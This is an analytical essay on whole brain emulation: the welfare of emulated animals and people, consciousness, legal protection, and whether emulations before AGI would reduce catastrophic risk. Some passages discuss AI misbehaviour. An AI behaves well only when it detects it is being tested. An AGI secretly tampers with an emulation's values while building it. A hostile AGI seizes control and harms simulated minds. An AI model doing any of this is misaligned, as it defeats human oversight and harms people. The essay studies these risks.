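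A copy who commands an army or guards the data centre is much harder to switch off, and no court has authority over two hostile governments. In these positions, a group of loyal copies would have an advantage that contracts cannot provide. The group would also lose little from frequent restarts, since a guard needs to learn less than an engineer. Shulman's argument is therefore stronger as a warning about political and military power than as a forecast of who would win in the market. He also thought that the same loyalty could help superorganisms enforce treaties with each other.

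## How could emulated people and animals be harmed?

If emulations can suffer, their owners could hurt them more easily than anyone can hurt a human worker, and in far greater numbers. An owner could control an emulated engineer by pausing, editing or deleting her, without needing threats or locked doors. The harm would begin before anyone emulated a human, with the animals that researchers use to develop the technology.

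### Test animals and the principle of analogy

Sloat reports in *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One* that Sandberg expects researchers to start with pond snails and fruit flies and then move on to mice. Emulated animals might eventually replace live ones in laboratories. But Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reports his warning that accurate emulations will probably require experiments on live animals first. A mouse project would kill mice to scan their brains, and would kill more whenever a test failed. This would harm the mice whether or not software can suffer, though their number would be small compared with the millions that laboratories already use each year.

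It is harder to say what researchers owe the emulated mouse. Under the principle of analogy proposed in *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014), we should assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*). For example, if pinching a live rat's tail for no good reason is wrong, so is pinching an emulated rat's.

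Evidence can overturn the assumption. Sandberg gives two examples in Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*. If the electrical activity inside the model looks nothing like the animal's, the model is probably a poor copy. If the activity looks like an epileptic seizure, the model is probably not conscious either, but he finds this case more worrying because the model is closer to a real brain.

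The principle is useful because it lets an ethics committee make decisions without a theory of consciousness. But it has the same faults as existing rules. Laboratories face few restrictions on what they do to invertebrates, so even a perfect emulation of a fly would get almost no protection.

Michael Andregg, Eon's chief executive, wrote in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026) that the behaviour of the company's virtual fly was 91 per cent accurate using only the wiring, the strength of each connection, a map of which neurons excite others and which inhibit them, and a simple rule for when neurons fire. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026), he has also said that nobody knows what the fly experiences, but that the company takes seriously the possibility that it experiences something.

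Under the principle of analogy, there is already strong evidence against treating this model like a real fly. It can't learn or get hungry, and most of the brain was silent in tests of the brain model it uses. Its lifelike behaviour is only weak evidence that it resembles a real fly in the ways that matter. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* describes a network based on a worm's wiring that controls a virtual fly's body. If a worm's connectome can make a virtual fly walk, walking does not show that a model has anything like a fly's mind.

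A later model with plasticity, hunger and normal activity throughout the brain would deserve more caution. Sandberg suggests virtual painkillers, which leave out the signals that correspond to pain. This would interfere very little with most experiments, but it would not work for research on pain itself, and it would not prevent fear or boredom.

### Damaged early versions

The first human emulations will probably have something wrong with them. *Does whole brain emulation entail…* distinguishes disorders already present in the scanned brain from flaws that the builders introduce. A wrong value for one chemical might leave the emulated engineer panicking or hallucinating, and if it also damaged her speech, she could not tell anyone.

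The philosopher Thomas Metzinger compares the first conscious machines to infants whom scientists create with mental disabilities to study them. He argues that no ethics committee would approve creating such infants, but that the machines would have nobody on the committee to speak for them. In *Two Principles for Robot Ethics*, Metzinger (2013) proposed a principle of "negative synthetic phenomenology" against creating artificial suffering. He favours banning all research on artificial consciousness.

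An engineer, unlike an infant, can agree to the risk before being scanned. The risk is large because the scan will most likely destroy her brain. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg compares being scanned to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. Someone who was already dying would have much less to lose.

Even with the engineer's agreement, researchers would still have to decide what to do with a copy that goes wrong. Sandberg reasons that if doctors may not end the life of a human in the same condition, researchers may not switch off the emulation either, and they could accumulate many such patients with no realistic chance of a cure. Running one emulation would cost about $350 million a year at present prices, so no project could afford to keep many of them running. Pausing a damaged copy until somebody could repair her would cost little more than storage. This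 seems the best available option, although a permanent pause is hard to tell apart from death. The engineer could make these decisions easier by leaving instructions before the scan on when to pause or delete a copy.

### Abuse by owners and thieves

A working emulation would face different dangers. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma from scans of thousands of volunteers. The company finds that Emma does office work best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a pleasant vacation, so it keeps returning her to that state. Emma might enjoy each shift, but she never gets the next vacation, and she is wrong about nearly everything that matters in her life.

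An owner could also edit a worker until she liked her job. Bradley and Saad argue that her contentment would not amount to consent, since the owner produced it. It would also remove the usual warning sign, because she would tell an inspector who asked that she was not unhappy.

Deletion is harder to judge. Sandberg says death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and because it irreversibly ends a person's experience and identity. A recent backup makes deletion much less serious, but if the last backup is ten years old, the loss is much closer to a death. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) suggests that physics may prevent anyone from making a perfect copy of a living brain. If so, killing a human could differ morally from deleting an emulation, whether or not emulations are conscious. Some emulated people would accept deletion, as members of Shulman's superorganisms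 do, but an owner could delete an emulation without asking.

Running faster or slower than real time could cut an emulation off from everyone she knows. At five times human speed, an hour's phone call with her sister would feel like five hours to the engineer. At 1,000 times, she would wait nearly 17 hours while her sister thought for a minute. If she instead ran 120 times slower than real time, like Feng's model, four months would pass outside for each day she experienced, and her sister could grow old within what felt to her like a year. Sandberg has therefore suggested that emulations might have a right to run in real time.

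A pirated copy would be worst off, because nobody who cared about her would know she existed. The thief could isolate or torture her for as long as he could pay for the computers.

### How copies multiply suffering

The amount of experience that a group of emulations has is

subjective years = copies × speed × calendar years

In one year, 1,000 copies of the engineer running at five times human speed live a combined 5,000 years. If a fault in her scan causes a constant headache, all 1,000 copies have it. Someone could repair them all just as easily, but only if they noticed the fault and had a reason to fix it. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) cites Metzinger's fear of a "suffering explosion", in which people create artificial minds in huge numbers without being able to tell what those minds feel.

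In Bradley and Saad's story, Emma lives through about 10 million subjective years in one stage of her training, and her copies then spend about 10 billion in further tests. Nothing on this scale will be possible soon. Colossus 2 could run about 75 emulations. At five times human speed, they would live a combined 375 subjective years per calendar year, so the tests would take about 27 million years. But if computing keeps getting cheaper at the present rate, the same money will buy about 1,000 times as much in 17 years, enough for roughly 375,000 subjective years per calendar year.

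Philosophers disagree about whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences or one, and *Replication Ethics* (2017) examines how much ethical weight several emulations of one brain should carry. The answer affects how much harm a company does if it runs the same painful test a thousand times with nothing changed. Even if identical copies share one experience, that would do little to reduce concern about emulated workers, because their experiences diverge as soon as they get different tasks.

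### Would an emulation feel anything?

According to functionalism, a mental state such as a belief or a pain is defined by its causes and effects, whatever material it runs on. If functionalism is true and the emulation reproduces the relevant causes and effects, the emulated engineer feels pain as the original did. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, by Schwitzgebel and Garza, argues that only psychological and social properties bear directly on how we should treat a being, so running on silicon does not justify treating her worse.

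Two leading theories of consciousness are functionalist, and software could meet the conditions set by either. According to the higher-order theory, a mental state becomes conscious when the mind has a thought about it. According to the global workspace theory, a mental state becomes conscious when it is available to many other processes, such as speech and reasoning.

*Everything and More* (Mandelbaum, 2022) contrasts functionalist theories with a biological theory, on which consciousness depends on the brain's machinery and the way it converts signals between electrical and chemical form. The philosopher Ned Block argues for the biological theory using an experiment in which people briefly see three rows of four letters. If a cue then tells them which row to report, they can name three or four letters from any row. Without a cue, they can name only three or four of the twelve. Block infers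 that they consciously saw all the letters but that most were never available for report, which would be a problem for the global workspace theory. Other philosophers dispute this reading. Even if Block is right, the experiment counts against particular functionalist theories and does not show that only living tissue can be conscious.

Mandelbaum argues that we should be sceptical that copying a connectome would reproduce a mind, though he does not claim that the biological theory is true or that emulation is impossible. A connectome leaves out the hormones and brain chemicals that help set a person's mood. Defenders of emulation must therefore either accept the biological theory or admit that the model needs detail below the level of the neuron, perhaps far below.

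Much of this is an argument against crude emulation, since Schons and others already plan to add plasticity and chemistry. They treat detail below the neuron as mainly a matter of resources, unless it goes down to single molecules. The biological theory is a more serious objection, because no amount of detail in ordinary software would meet its requirements.

Mandelbaum also doubts that anything could be motivated without feelings, so an upload that lacked them might do nothing at all. If he is right, the fact that an emulated engineer worked hard of her own accord would be evidence that she felt something.

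On other views, consciousness depends on physical causes but doesn't require living cells. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* distinguishes a simulation, which shares only a mathematical structure with the brain, from a duplicate, which shares its relevant physical properties and causal processes. If consciousness requires a duplicate, the engineer might feel pain on chips with physical artificial neurons but not on ordinary processors, even if she behaved the same way on both.

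The best-known theory of this type is integrated information theory, which links consciousness to how strongly the parts of a physical system affect one another. *The case for emulating insect brains* (2018) treats the theory as support for the view that emulations could be conscious. This is doubtful, because the theory's leading proponents, Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, conclude that an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness even while simulating a human brain.

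Sandberg suggests that we may need to emulate a human and ask her whether she is conscious. Her answer would be less informative than it sounds, because an accurate emulation would reproduce whatever makes the original person say she is conscious, whether or not the emulation felt anything. If she denied being conscious, the most likely explanation would be a fault in the model.

We will probably have to decide how to treat emulations without knowing whether they are conscious. Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to give an emulation like Emma at least a 50 per cent chance of being conscious and having moral interests, and unreasonable, on current evidence, to give less than a 1 per cent chance that its interests are comparable to a human's. These are judgements, but the argument does not depend on precise numbers. One per cent of 10 billion years is 100 million years, more than a million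 human lifetimes. People would not accept a 1 per cent risk of serious harm from an airline, and the case for caution with emulations seems at least as strong when the precautions require little money or effort.

### Would she be the same person?

Even if the emulation is conscious, it could be a new person with the engineer's memories. Sloat reports the neuroscientist Michael Cerullo's argument that identity can branch, so that every copy continues the original's consciousness as long as the psychological structure is continuous. Mandelbaum is more doubtful, because people often think of themselves as energetic or patient, and a model without the chemistry behind those traits might be too different to count as the same person.

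The answer to this question matters most for the volunteer, because it determines whether she survives the scan. It matters much less for how we should treat the copies, since a new person can suffer as much as the original. Other harms do not depend on either question.

| Harm | If emulations feel nothing | If they are conscious but new people |
|---|---|---|
| Pain, isolation, forced labour | No emulation suffers | New people suffer |
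| Destructive scan | The volunteer dies | The volunteer dies and somebody else begins |
| Experiments on live animals | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Theft of secrets | Unchanged | Unchanged, and the thief may hurt the copy as well |
| Impersonation | Unchanged | Unchanged |

A thief who runs the engineer's scan could question the copy about her passwords, her unpublished designs and what her friends told her in confidence. He could also make the copy phone her mother and ask for money, or use a synthetic voice that draws on the copy's memories. The mother could lose her savings even if the copy felt nothing. So lawmakers who think emulations are mere programs still have good reason to protect scans at least as strictly as medical records.

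### Who would protect them?

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, argues that emulations would be in danger even if researchers could prevent accidental suffering. He uses the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability, under which you are vulnerable to someone if you lack something you need to flourish, can get it only from them, and they are free to withhold it. An emulation would need computing power merely to exist, and its owner could switch that off. Small children are vulnerable in a similar way, but only until they grow up.

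Chomanski treats this vulnerability as a matter of degree. It falls if she has several independent suppliers, needs the thing less, or is protected by rules that limit the supplier's choice. To find out when it is acceptable to create such a being, he imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child and implant a device that lets a man named Balthasar change her personality or kill her by remote control. It would be acceptable for Balthasar to take the offer in a world where everyone always acts justly, but not in a world of sadists. The real world lies between the two, so Chomanski concludes that the answer depends mostly on what institutions stop people from abusing their power.

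Chomanski doubts that licensing or review boards would protect emulations. Companies might gain control of a licensing system, and there is little solid evidence that the review boards that approve medical research protect its subjects. Sandberg proposed that emulations should own the hardware they run on, with encryption and tamper-resistant machines for extra security. Chomanski objects that the people enforcing laws protecting that ownership would be as selfish as everyone else.

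He would instead let emulations pay competing agencies to protect them, or choose their citizenship so that governments competed for their taxes. Either arrangement would give somebody a financial interest in keeping them safe. Emulated animals could not sign contracts, so he suggests letting other people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. He admits that the reward for finding abuse could be large enough to make people want it to happen.

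Competition would probably help emulations who were already fairly free, but it would do much less for the rest. If Malthusian competition pushes wages down to running costs, the engineer will have nothing left to pay an agency, and if AGI does her job for less, she may have no income at all. A captive copy cannot choose another provider. Even when the engineer can move to a better host, the old one may secretly keep a copy of her. She would need laws and secure hardware to prevent this, so Chomanski's proposal seems to depend on Sandberg's. The best time to arrange protection is before the scan, when she can still refuse, and Chomanski notes that people could do this if emulation preserved their identity.

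Paying people to find abused emulations seems like a promising way to protect emulated humans as well as emulated animals. Running a pirated emulation of an engineer would currently take about 20,000 chips, and their electricity use would be hard to hide, but detection will get harder as computers improve.

If every copy could vote, a company could win an election by making enough copies. But denying all copies the vote might leave a million people with no say in the laws that govern them. One compromise would be to give each scanned person's copies a single vote to share, while protecting every copy equally against torture and forced labour.

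### Safe emulations or well-treated ones?

Measures that protect humans from emulations may be abusive. Bradley and Saad list ten wrongs that Emma's makers plausibly commit while trying to give her safe values: wrongful creation, destruction, infliction of suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting of her abilities, and denial of political rights.

Many of these harms come from testing. Emma's makers want to know whether she would seize power if she could. If they ask, she may lie, so they make her believe that she has escaped and watch what she does. If she chooses badly, they erase her memory, adjust her brain and try again. They also test her under bereavement and betrayal, because her values have to survive those too. It would be kinder to tell her that these situations are staged, but then the tests would reveal less.

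Her makers might reply that her life is good overall, or that they could add enough pleasure to make up for the pain, but pleasure for the finished Emma does nothing for the earlier versions they deleted. They might also say that a less scrupulous rival would treat emulations worse. Bradley and Saad answer that if every company reasons this way, the race they all fear will continue. Emma's consent could not easily justify the process either, because the process shapes the mind that would consent.

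The last point is much weaker for a faithful copy of one person. The engineer has values before anybody scans her, and she could agree to specified tests, including deceptive ones, much as spies accept secret vetting. Her emulation should also need far less reshaping than Emma, who begins as an incoherent average of thousands of brains. But Schons expects researchers to pool data from many people, so the first human emulations may resemble Emma more than the engineer.

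Bradley and Saad conclude that developers should delay systems like Emma until they can solve these problems. This seems right for composite emulations, because there is no original person who could consent and the early versions would probably be badly disordered. Faithful copies of informed volunteers would be easier to justify, but even they would need some testing, since an engineer who was trustworthy as one person might not be trustworthy as a million copies.

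## Would it be safer to have emulations before AGI?

Having emulations first might be safer if humanity could choose the order. An emulated person would start out with human motives, and a team of emulated researchers might make AGI safer than anyone else could. But AGI would probably follow, so people would have to survive the arrival of both technologies. A failed attempt to get emulation first could also produce something more dangerous than either.

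AGI will very probably arrive before emulations, but the question still matters. Some people want to fund emulation as a defence against dangerous AI, and a long ban on more advanced AI could give emulation time to catch up.

### What supporters hope for

Suppose the engineer works on making AI safe, and her colleagues have known her for 20 years to be honest and careful. A faithful emulation of her would be honest and careful too, and nobody would have to work out how to put honesty into software. Eth thinks giving good values to an AGI built from scratch would be extremely hard, because its makers would have to specify values such as fairness and happiness in terms a machine could use. He also expects small mistakes to matter less in an emulation, since brains tolerate small disturbances and AGI might not.

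Knowledge of human psychology would be useful even before the first emulation ran. Salamon suggested in 2011 that an emulation project could use it to choose whom to scan and to design institutions that give emulations good reasons to behave well. 80,000 Hours thinks researchers will very likely emulate simple animals such as worms before humans, which would give society some warning and time to prepare.

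Eth doubts that the first emulations would take over the world, because billions of human-level minds already exist and none has done so. He also argues that the brain's messy design would slow down any attempt to make an emulation more intelligent. Bostrom was less confident and, according to *Superintelligence 27*, saw no clear reason to expect a slower change. He also thought that a slower change might be easier to control but would make it more likely that several rival powers emerged. Eth's comparison overlooks the possibility that a million copies of the engineer might share one person's aims, unlike the world's billions of people.

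The biggest hope is that emulated researchers could work on AI safety much faster than humans can. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online discussion between the researcher David Dalrymple (known as davidad), Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart, who works on AI safety, presents this as an alternative to slowing AI down or making safety researchers more productive. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon illustrates the possible benefit with the nuclear bomb, which the United States built about four years before the next country. If a country had the same lead in AI and could run emulated researchers at 1,000 times human speed, the researchers would experience 4,000 years in which to work on safety before its rival caught up.

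Computers would also seem slower to emulated researchers running at a thousand times human speed. If training an AI model took three months, the wait would feel like 250 years to them. Salamon's 2011 abstract suggests that they would therefore think much more per unit of computing power, and rely more on understanding AI and less on brute force.

But these speeds are far beyond present chips, which could run an emulation at about five times human speed at most. At that speed, a four-year lead would give the engineer 20 years of working time. If 75 copies of the engineer filled the largest known data centre, they would do 1,500 years of work in those four years. A government could get the same amount of work by employing 375 people for four years, at a tiny fraction of the cost. The argument from speed is therefore strong only if emulation arrives after computing has become much cheaper and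 faster. Its arrival would also be most likely to start a war then.

### Two dangers instead of one

Bostrom's main objection is that a world that gets emulations first has to survive both their arrival and the later arrival of AGI. The structure of the human brain limits how far anyone can improve an emulation, and AGI has no such limit, so somebody would still want to build it. Salamon points out that if human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can design it faster. If AGI comes first and goes well, it will be more powerful than any emulations that follow, so they may add little danger.

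Each of these dangers is a transition risk, meaning the chance that a technology's arrival causes a catastrophe, whenever it arrives. Delaying AGI by ten years reduces its transition risk only if people use that time to prepare.

Eth sees some merit in the objection, but replies that emulations could change how dangerous AGI's arrival is. He considers that arrival much more dangerous than the arrival of emulations, so he thinks emulations matter most for their effect on it, and he expects them to make it safer. The people scanned might be unusually intelligent and ethical, partly because most people would prefer uploading someone more ethical than themselves to uploading someone less ethical. Emulations could also think faster than biological humans, and so give AI much more feedback from which to learn human values. Eth argues that if a team of such emulations could not make AGI safe, biological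 humans would be even less likely to.

Bostrom had already accepted part of this. *Superintelligence 27* reports his view that AGI should arrive less explosively in a world that already has many fast emulations, and that AI is probably easier to control when its controllers are closer to it in ability. The group with the first emulations might also be so far ahead that it could develop AGI without much interference from rivals. He concluded that emulation probably reduces the risk from the first transition, but that its effect on the total risk is unclear once a second transition follows.

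The weakest part of Eth's reply is his assumption about who gets scanned. People may choose carefully while there are only a few emulations and the public is watching, but in the economy Hanson describes, companies copy whoever is most profitable. Eth admits this, and adds that fierce competition could lead companies to treat safeguards on AGI as a luxury. Hanson, however, expects typical emulations to be more patient and law-abiding than most people today, and to make fewer mistakes. Emulations might make AGI's arrival safer or more dangerous, depending largely on whether companies have begun copying them in large numbers by then.

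Eth sums up his view in a J-shaped graph, with likeness to the human brain along the bottom and expected safety up the side. AGI built from the ground up is on the left, at a moderate height. The line falls to its lowest point at brain-inspired AI, because borrowing from the brain makes a system messier and harder to align with any chosen values. It then climbs steeply near a full copy of a brain and ends higher than it began, because a close copy also has human values.

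The graph has no numbers and illustrates an argument, not measurements. Its left end may also be too low, because Eth was thinking of AGI whose makers have to define human values for it, while today's leading AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the 2026 memo, argues that these systems already contain a rich model of human values. This weakens Eth's case, though less than it might seem, because an AI can model human values without pursuing them.

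### How much safer would AGI have to become?

A formula makes the disagreement clearer. Let *e* be the chance that the arrival of emulations ends in catastrophe, and *a* the chance that AGI's arrival does if it comes first. Let *a*′ be the risk from AGI when emulations already exist, and *r* the risk from emulations that remains after AGI has arrived safely. Emulation first is safer if

(1 − *e*)(1 − *a*′) > (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*)

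The left side is the chance of surviving emulations and then AGI, and the right side is the chance of surviving AGI and then whatever danger emulations still pose.

As an invented example, suppose *a* is 20 per cent, *e* is 5 per cent and *r* is 1 per cent. With AGI first, the chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.99, or 79.2 per cent. With emulations first, it is 0.95 × (1 − *a*′), which is higher only if *a*′ is below about 16.6 per cent. Emulations would therefore have to remove about a sixth of AGI's danger to make up for their own.

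The result depends heavily on how dangerous AGI is to begin with. The table keeps *e* at 5 per cent and *r* at 1 per cent.

| AGI's risk if it comes first | Emulation first is safer if AGI's risk falls below |
|---|---|
| 4% | Never safer |
| 10% | 6.2% |
| 20% | 16.6% |
| 50% | 47.9% |

The more likely someone thinks AGI is to end in catastrophe, the less emulations need to reduce that risk to be worth developing first. If they put the chance at 50 per cent, a slight reduction is enough, but at 4 per cent they should prefer AGI first even if emulations would make it perfectly safe. Bostrom likewise lists pessimism about whether humans can solve the problem of controlling AI as one reason to favour emulation.

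The formula leaves out the risk of waiting. Suppose getting emulations first delays AGI by 20 years, and that nuclear war, pandemics and other unrelated dangers together carry a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year. The delay then adds a risk of about 2 per cent, and *a*′ has to fall below about 15 per cent instead of 16.6.

It also assumes that people can choose which technology comes first, when in fact they can only try. An attempt to get emulations first might produce brain-inspired AI instead, since the same research helps both. Suppose emulations would reduce *a*′ to 12 per cent. A successful attempt then gives a 0.95 × 0.88 = 83.6 per cent chance of survival, which is 4.4 points better than AGI first. Suppose also that brain-inspired AI has a 30 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of survival. If *q* is the chance that the attempt goes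 wrong in this way, it is worth making only if

(1 − *q*) × 83.6% + *q* × 70% > 79.2%

This holds if *q* is below about 32 per cent.

At present, both of these outcomes are much less likely than a third, in which ordinary AGI arrives before the attempt gets anywhere and the risk stays the same. The attempt helps on balance only if success is at least 2.1 times as likely as brain-inspired AI, because brain-inspired AI would raise the risk by 9.2 points and success would lower it by only 4.4. A project with a 1 in 100 chance of each would probably have no effect, but on average it would do more harm than good.

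Eth sets a stricter condition, favouring faster progress on emulation only if this does not make brain-inspired AI more likely to come first. He therefore recommends developing nanoscale probes to study living brains, which he thinks emulation needs much more than brain-inspired AI does. Salamon is least certain about this part of the plan, because better computers, brain imaging and neuroscience would speed up brain-like AI too.

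### Could people trust the emulations?

Emulations can make AGI safer only if people can rely on their work. According to the 2026 memo, even an emulation of somebody trustworthy may not be reliable, since slight errors in the model could change the person's character. The memo says the result could quite possibly be someone "effectively drunk or insane".

Some supporters have similar worries. According to *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, Dalrymple has said that if the software did not reproduce plasticity, an upload might resemble H.M., a patient who could not form new memories. Such an upload could not do research that takes months. In the same discussion, Sandberg says that the dispute depends on whether an upload would be human-like or merely "humanish", behaving much like a person but working differently inside.

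The difference matters because familiar psychology is one of the main attractions of emulation. Sandberg points out that human minds usually go wrong in ways we recognise. The engineer's colleagues would notice if she became paranoid or started drinking, but they might not notice the early signs of a fault that no human has ever had. Sandberg thinks experiments could settle the matter by checking whether the model's responses have the same causes as those of the biological system. This should work well for quick responses, which researchers can compare with recordings from living tissue, but much less well for slow changes in character, for which they have hardly any recordings.

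Even a faithful emulation might not stay faithful. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises a workshop at which Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supports research on AI risk, described an "uncanny valley" of very capable emulations that are not quite human. He asked what would happen if giving up part of an emulation's humanity brought some other advantage. On Eth's graph, such emulations would move from the safe right-hand end towards brain-inspired AI, and the line is steepest there. A company that removed the engineer's need for friendship so that she would work longer might also remove much of the reason for trusting her.

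The most ambitious plan is to increase the engineer's intelligence until she is a superintelligence with human values. The memo objects that if small chemical changes can alter a personality, making someone far more intelligent could alter it much more, and that the effects would probably be harder to understand than those of changing an AI whose designers control its structure. Salamon, who is much more hopeful about emulation, also warns that edited brains could quickly become inhuman. Tallinn doubted that emulation could help people keep up with AI at all, and compared the idea to helping horses compete with cars. This plan seems the least promising use of emulations, because it gives up their likeness to a known person, which is what made them attractive.

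A more modest plan is to study the emulation as a working example of human values, without relying on her to do anything. One objection in the memo is that researchers can interview and observe living people without killing them. Another is that one emulation might not represent humanity, so researchers might have to scan many people.

The memo also questions whether a perfect emulation would be more trustworthy than AI. It argues that people can see much more of what happens inside language models, and will have put far more effort into designing and testing them. 80,000 Hours suggests instead that emulations might be easier to interpret, because we have so much experience of human minds.

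The memo's point about visibility is not very strong. An emulation is software, so its operators could record every neuron, though they would lack experience in interpreting the recordings. The point about testing is better. Developers can try an AI model on millions of tasks before relying on it, but testing the engineer for 10,000 hours at $40,000 an hour would cost $400 million.

However, an AI might behave well only because it has worked out that somebody is testing it. The engineer has behaved well for 20 years, mostly when she had no reason to think anyone was watching. No AI has a record like this, and the record seems the best reason to trust her emulation with a few important decisions. But the biological engineer has the same record and costs far less, so employing her emulation makes sense only if the work needs many copies of her or faster thinking than a human is capable of.

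### A moratorium long enough to matter

Even trustworthy emulations would help only if they arrived in time. According to the memo, they would have no role if AI development simply continues, because AI would be far more capable by the time anyone had built them. The only case the memo takes seriously is one in which governments recognise that going beyond AGI is too dangerous, agree on a worldwide moratorium, and use the AI they already have to build emulations in about a year. The emulations then help to prepare for more powerful AI. The formula still applies to this case if *a* and *a*′ stand for the risk from that more powerful AI.

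According to the memo, spending money on emulation now would make this more likely to work only if the moratorium collapses in the short interval between the date when emulations would arrive with the money and the later date when they would arrive without it. If the moratorium holds for 50 years, emulations will arrive in time even without the money, and if it collapses after a month, they will be too late even with it.

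Suppose the moratorium has the same chance *h* of collapsing each month. Emulations take *T* months to build with the extra money, and would take *d* months longer without it. The chance that the money makes the difference is

exp(−*h* × *T*) × (1 − exp(−*h* × *d*))

The first factor is the chance that the moratorium survives until the emulations are ready. The second is the chance that it then collapses within *d* months. The memo estimates that spending $100 million before AGI would save only about 0.3 months, or nine days, mainly because AGI could redo most of the earlier work much better. The results below are for *T* = 12 months.

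| Expected length of the moratorium | Chance that arriving nine days earlier makes the difference |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.2% |
| 12 months | 0.9% |
| 5 years | 0.4% |

The chance is highest, but still below 1 per cent, when the moratorium is expected to last exactly as long as the emulations take to build. The memo uses 0.3 per cent because such good timing is unlikely.

It then assumes a 10 per cent chance that emulations are useful in principle and, if they are, a 10 per cent chance that the world agrees on a moratorium, which gives a 1 per cent chance of both. Finally, it assumes that having emulations before the moratorium collapses would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Multiplying 1 per cent by 0.3 per cent by 10 percentage points gives a reduction in risk of about three in a million for $100 million.

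According to the memo, spending $100 million is probably not worth the money, but spending $10 million might be, because the estimated benefit per dollar is five times as high. This conclusion is less secure than it looks. If the combined chance of useful emulations and a moratorium were 5 per cent instead of 1 per cent, which the evidence does not rule out, spending $100 million would have the same benefit per dollar as the memo estimates for $10 million.

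Supporters can also object that the memo covers only a moratorium that begins once AGI exists. If governments stopped AI development earlier, human scientists would have to do most of the work and emulation would take decades, so a large research programme could save much more time. If emulation is 20 years away and governments expect the moratorium to last 20 years on average, the same kind of calculation gives a 37 per cent chance that it lasts long enough. If the programme reduced the wait to 15 years, the chance would rise to 47 per cent. That is a big improvement, but the programme would cost billions of dollars, and its discoveries about the brain could help somebody break the moratorium.

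*2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), a report from the Foresight Institute, which promotes ambitious technologies, describes a meeting of about thirty researchers near Oxford. After many people began to expect AGI sooner, some participants wanted to speed up emulation so that human-aligned software would exist in time. By the supporters' own account in the report, this can work only if AGI is not extremely close, a concerted effort can greatly speed up emulation, and the hurry does not create other risks.

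The first condition now looks doubtful because some forecasters expect AGI within a few years. The second would be very expensive. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* mentions a cost of about $500 billion over 15 years, and Dalrymple's hope for human uploads before 2040 assumes unlimited funding. The three projects that won grants at the workshop received $6,000 in total.

Supporters have a better answer to the objection that emulations would cost too much to compete with AI. At the workshop, Jacob Cannell, an independent researcher, suggested that a few expensive uploads might be worth paying for if they helped make AGI behave well, after which AGI would do the ordinary work. The report also mentions that emulations could help supervise AI and give feedback for training it. Even expensive emulations could be worth using for this if they did the job better than human supervisors with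 AI tools. The memo expresses doubt that they would, and nobody can test this yet.

Salamon also raises the possibility that partially controlled AGI could build emulations, which would then design more capable AGI. This is close to the memo's scenario. Governments would have stopped AI development because they did not trust more powerful AI, yet they would rely on AI to trace the engineer's neurons and fill in whatever the scan had missed. The AI could make her more sympathetic to its own aims and hide the changes among 170 trillion synapses. Scientists could use several separate AIs to check the model, and her friends could look for changes in her character. But if people could check an AI's work well enough to rule out such tampering, they would already have solved much of the problem that emulations were meant to solve.

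## Does AGI remove these risks if it comes first, or if no brain is ever emulated?

AGI removes only some of these risks. It ends the risk that emulation research will make AGI arrive sooner, and it removes most of the commercial reason to run emulated workers. But a company can copy, speed up and delete an AGI as easily as it could an emulated engineer, so most of the other dangers can arise without anyone scanning a brain. How serious they are depends largely on who controls the AGI.

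### If a hostile AGI takes over

If an AGI with harmful goals seizes control of the world, it ends the danger emulations pose to humanity only by causing something worse. People would have no wages left to lose and no governments that could fight over the first emulated engineer.

Human-like minds could still suffer even if nobody's brain is scanned. Bostrom suggested the term mind crime for harm that an AI does to conscious beings inside its own computations. Suppose the AGI is trying to predict how the engineer, who is in hiding, would respond to a threat. It builds a detailed model of her from her emails and past behaviour, tries a different threat on each of 10,000 copies, and then deletes them all. If the model is detailed enough to feel fear, the AGI has terrified and killed 10,000 people.

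A friendly AGI could do the same kind of harm. Arbital's reference article *Mindcrime* stresses that we cannot tell from an AI's outward behaviour whether people are suffering inside it. An AGI that wanted to cure depression might test treatments on detailed models of depressed patients. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky adds that an AI that is not conscious might model future versions of itself that would be, and that these models might already be conscious. It could create and end very large numbers of them while deciding how to improve itself.

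It is hard to say how likely this is. The language model trained on a diary shows that predicting a person does not always require anything like a person, and an AGI with limited computing power would have good reason to use the crudest model that worked. Mind crime seems more likely if the AGI has computing power to spare, or if the question it is trying to answer depends on the details of how somebody thinks.

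One possible safeguard is what Yudkowsky calls a nonperson predicate, a test that can certify that a computation is not a person. The test may fail to clear some programs that aren't people, but it must never clear a program that is a person. Nobody knows how to write one that would also clear the complicated models an AGI would find useful, and a hostile AGI would have no reason to use it.

### If one authority controls AGI

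If AGI obeys one government or alliance, and that authority becomes too powerful to challenge, it would be what Bostrom calls a singleton. It could ban emulation, delay it until the laws were ready, or license a few projects. It could also stop anyone who tried to run a million emulated engineers in secret. A war over the first emulations would then be very unlikely, and companies could copy workers only as much as the singleton allowed.

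The result depends almost entirely on what the authority wants. One government might let dying people be scanned, guarantee each emulation enough computing power to keep running, and forbid anyone to copy it for profit. Another might scan political prisoners and interrogate their copies for as long as it liked.

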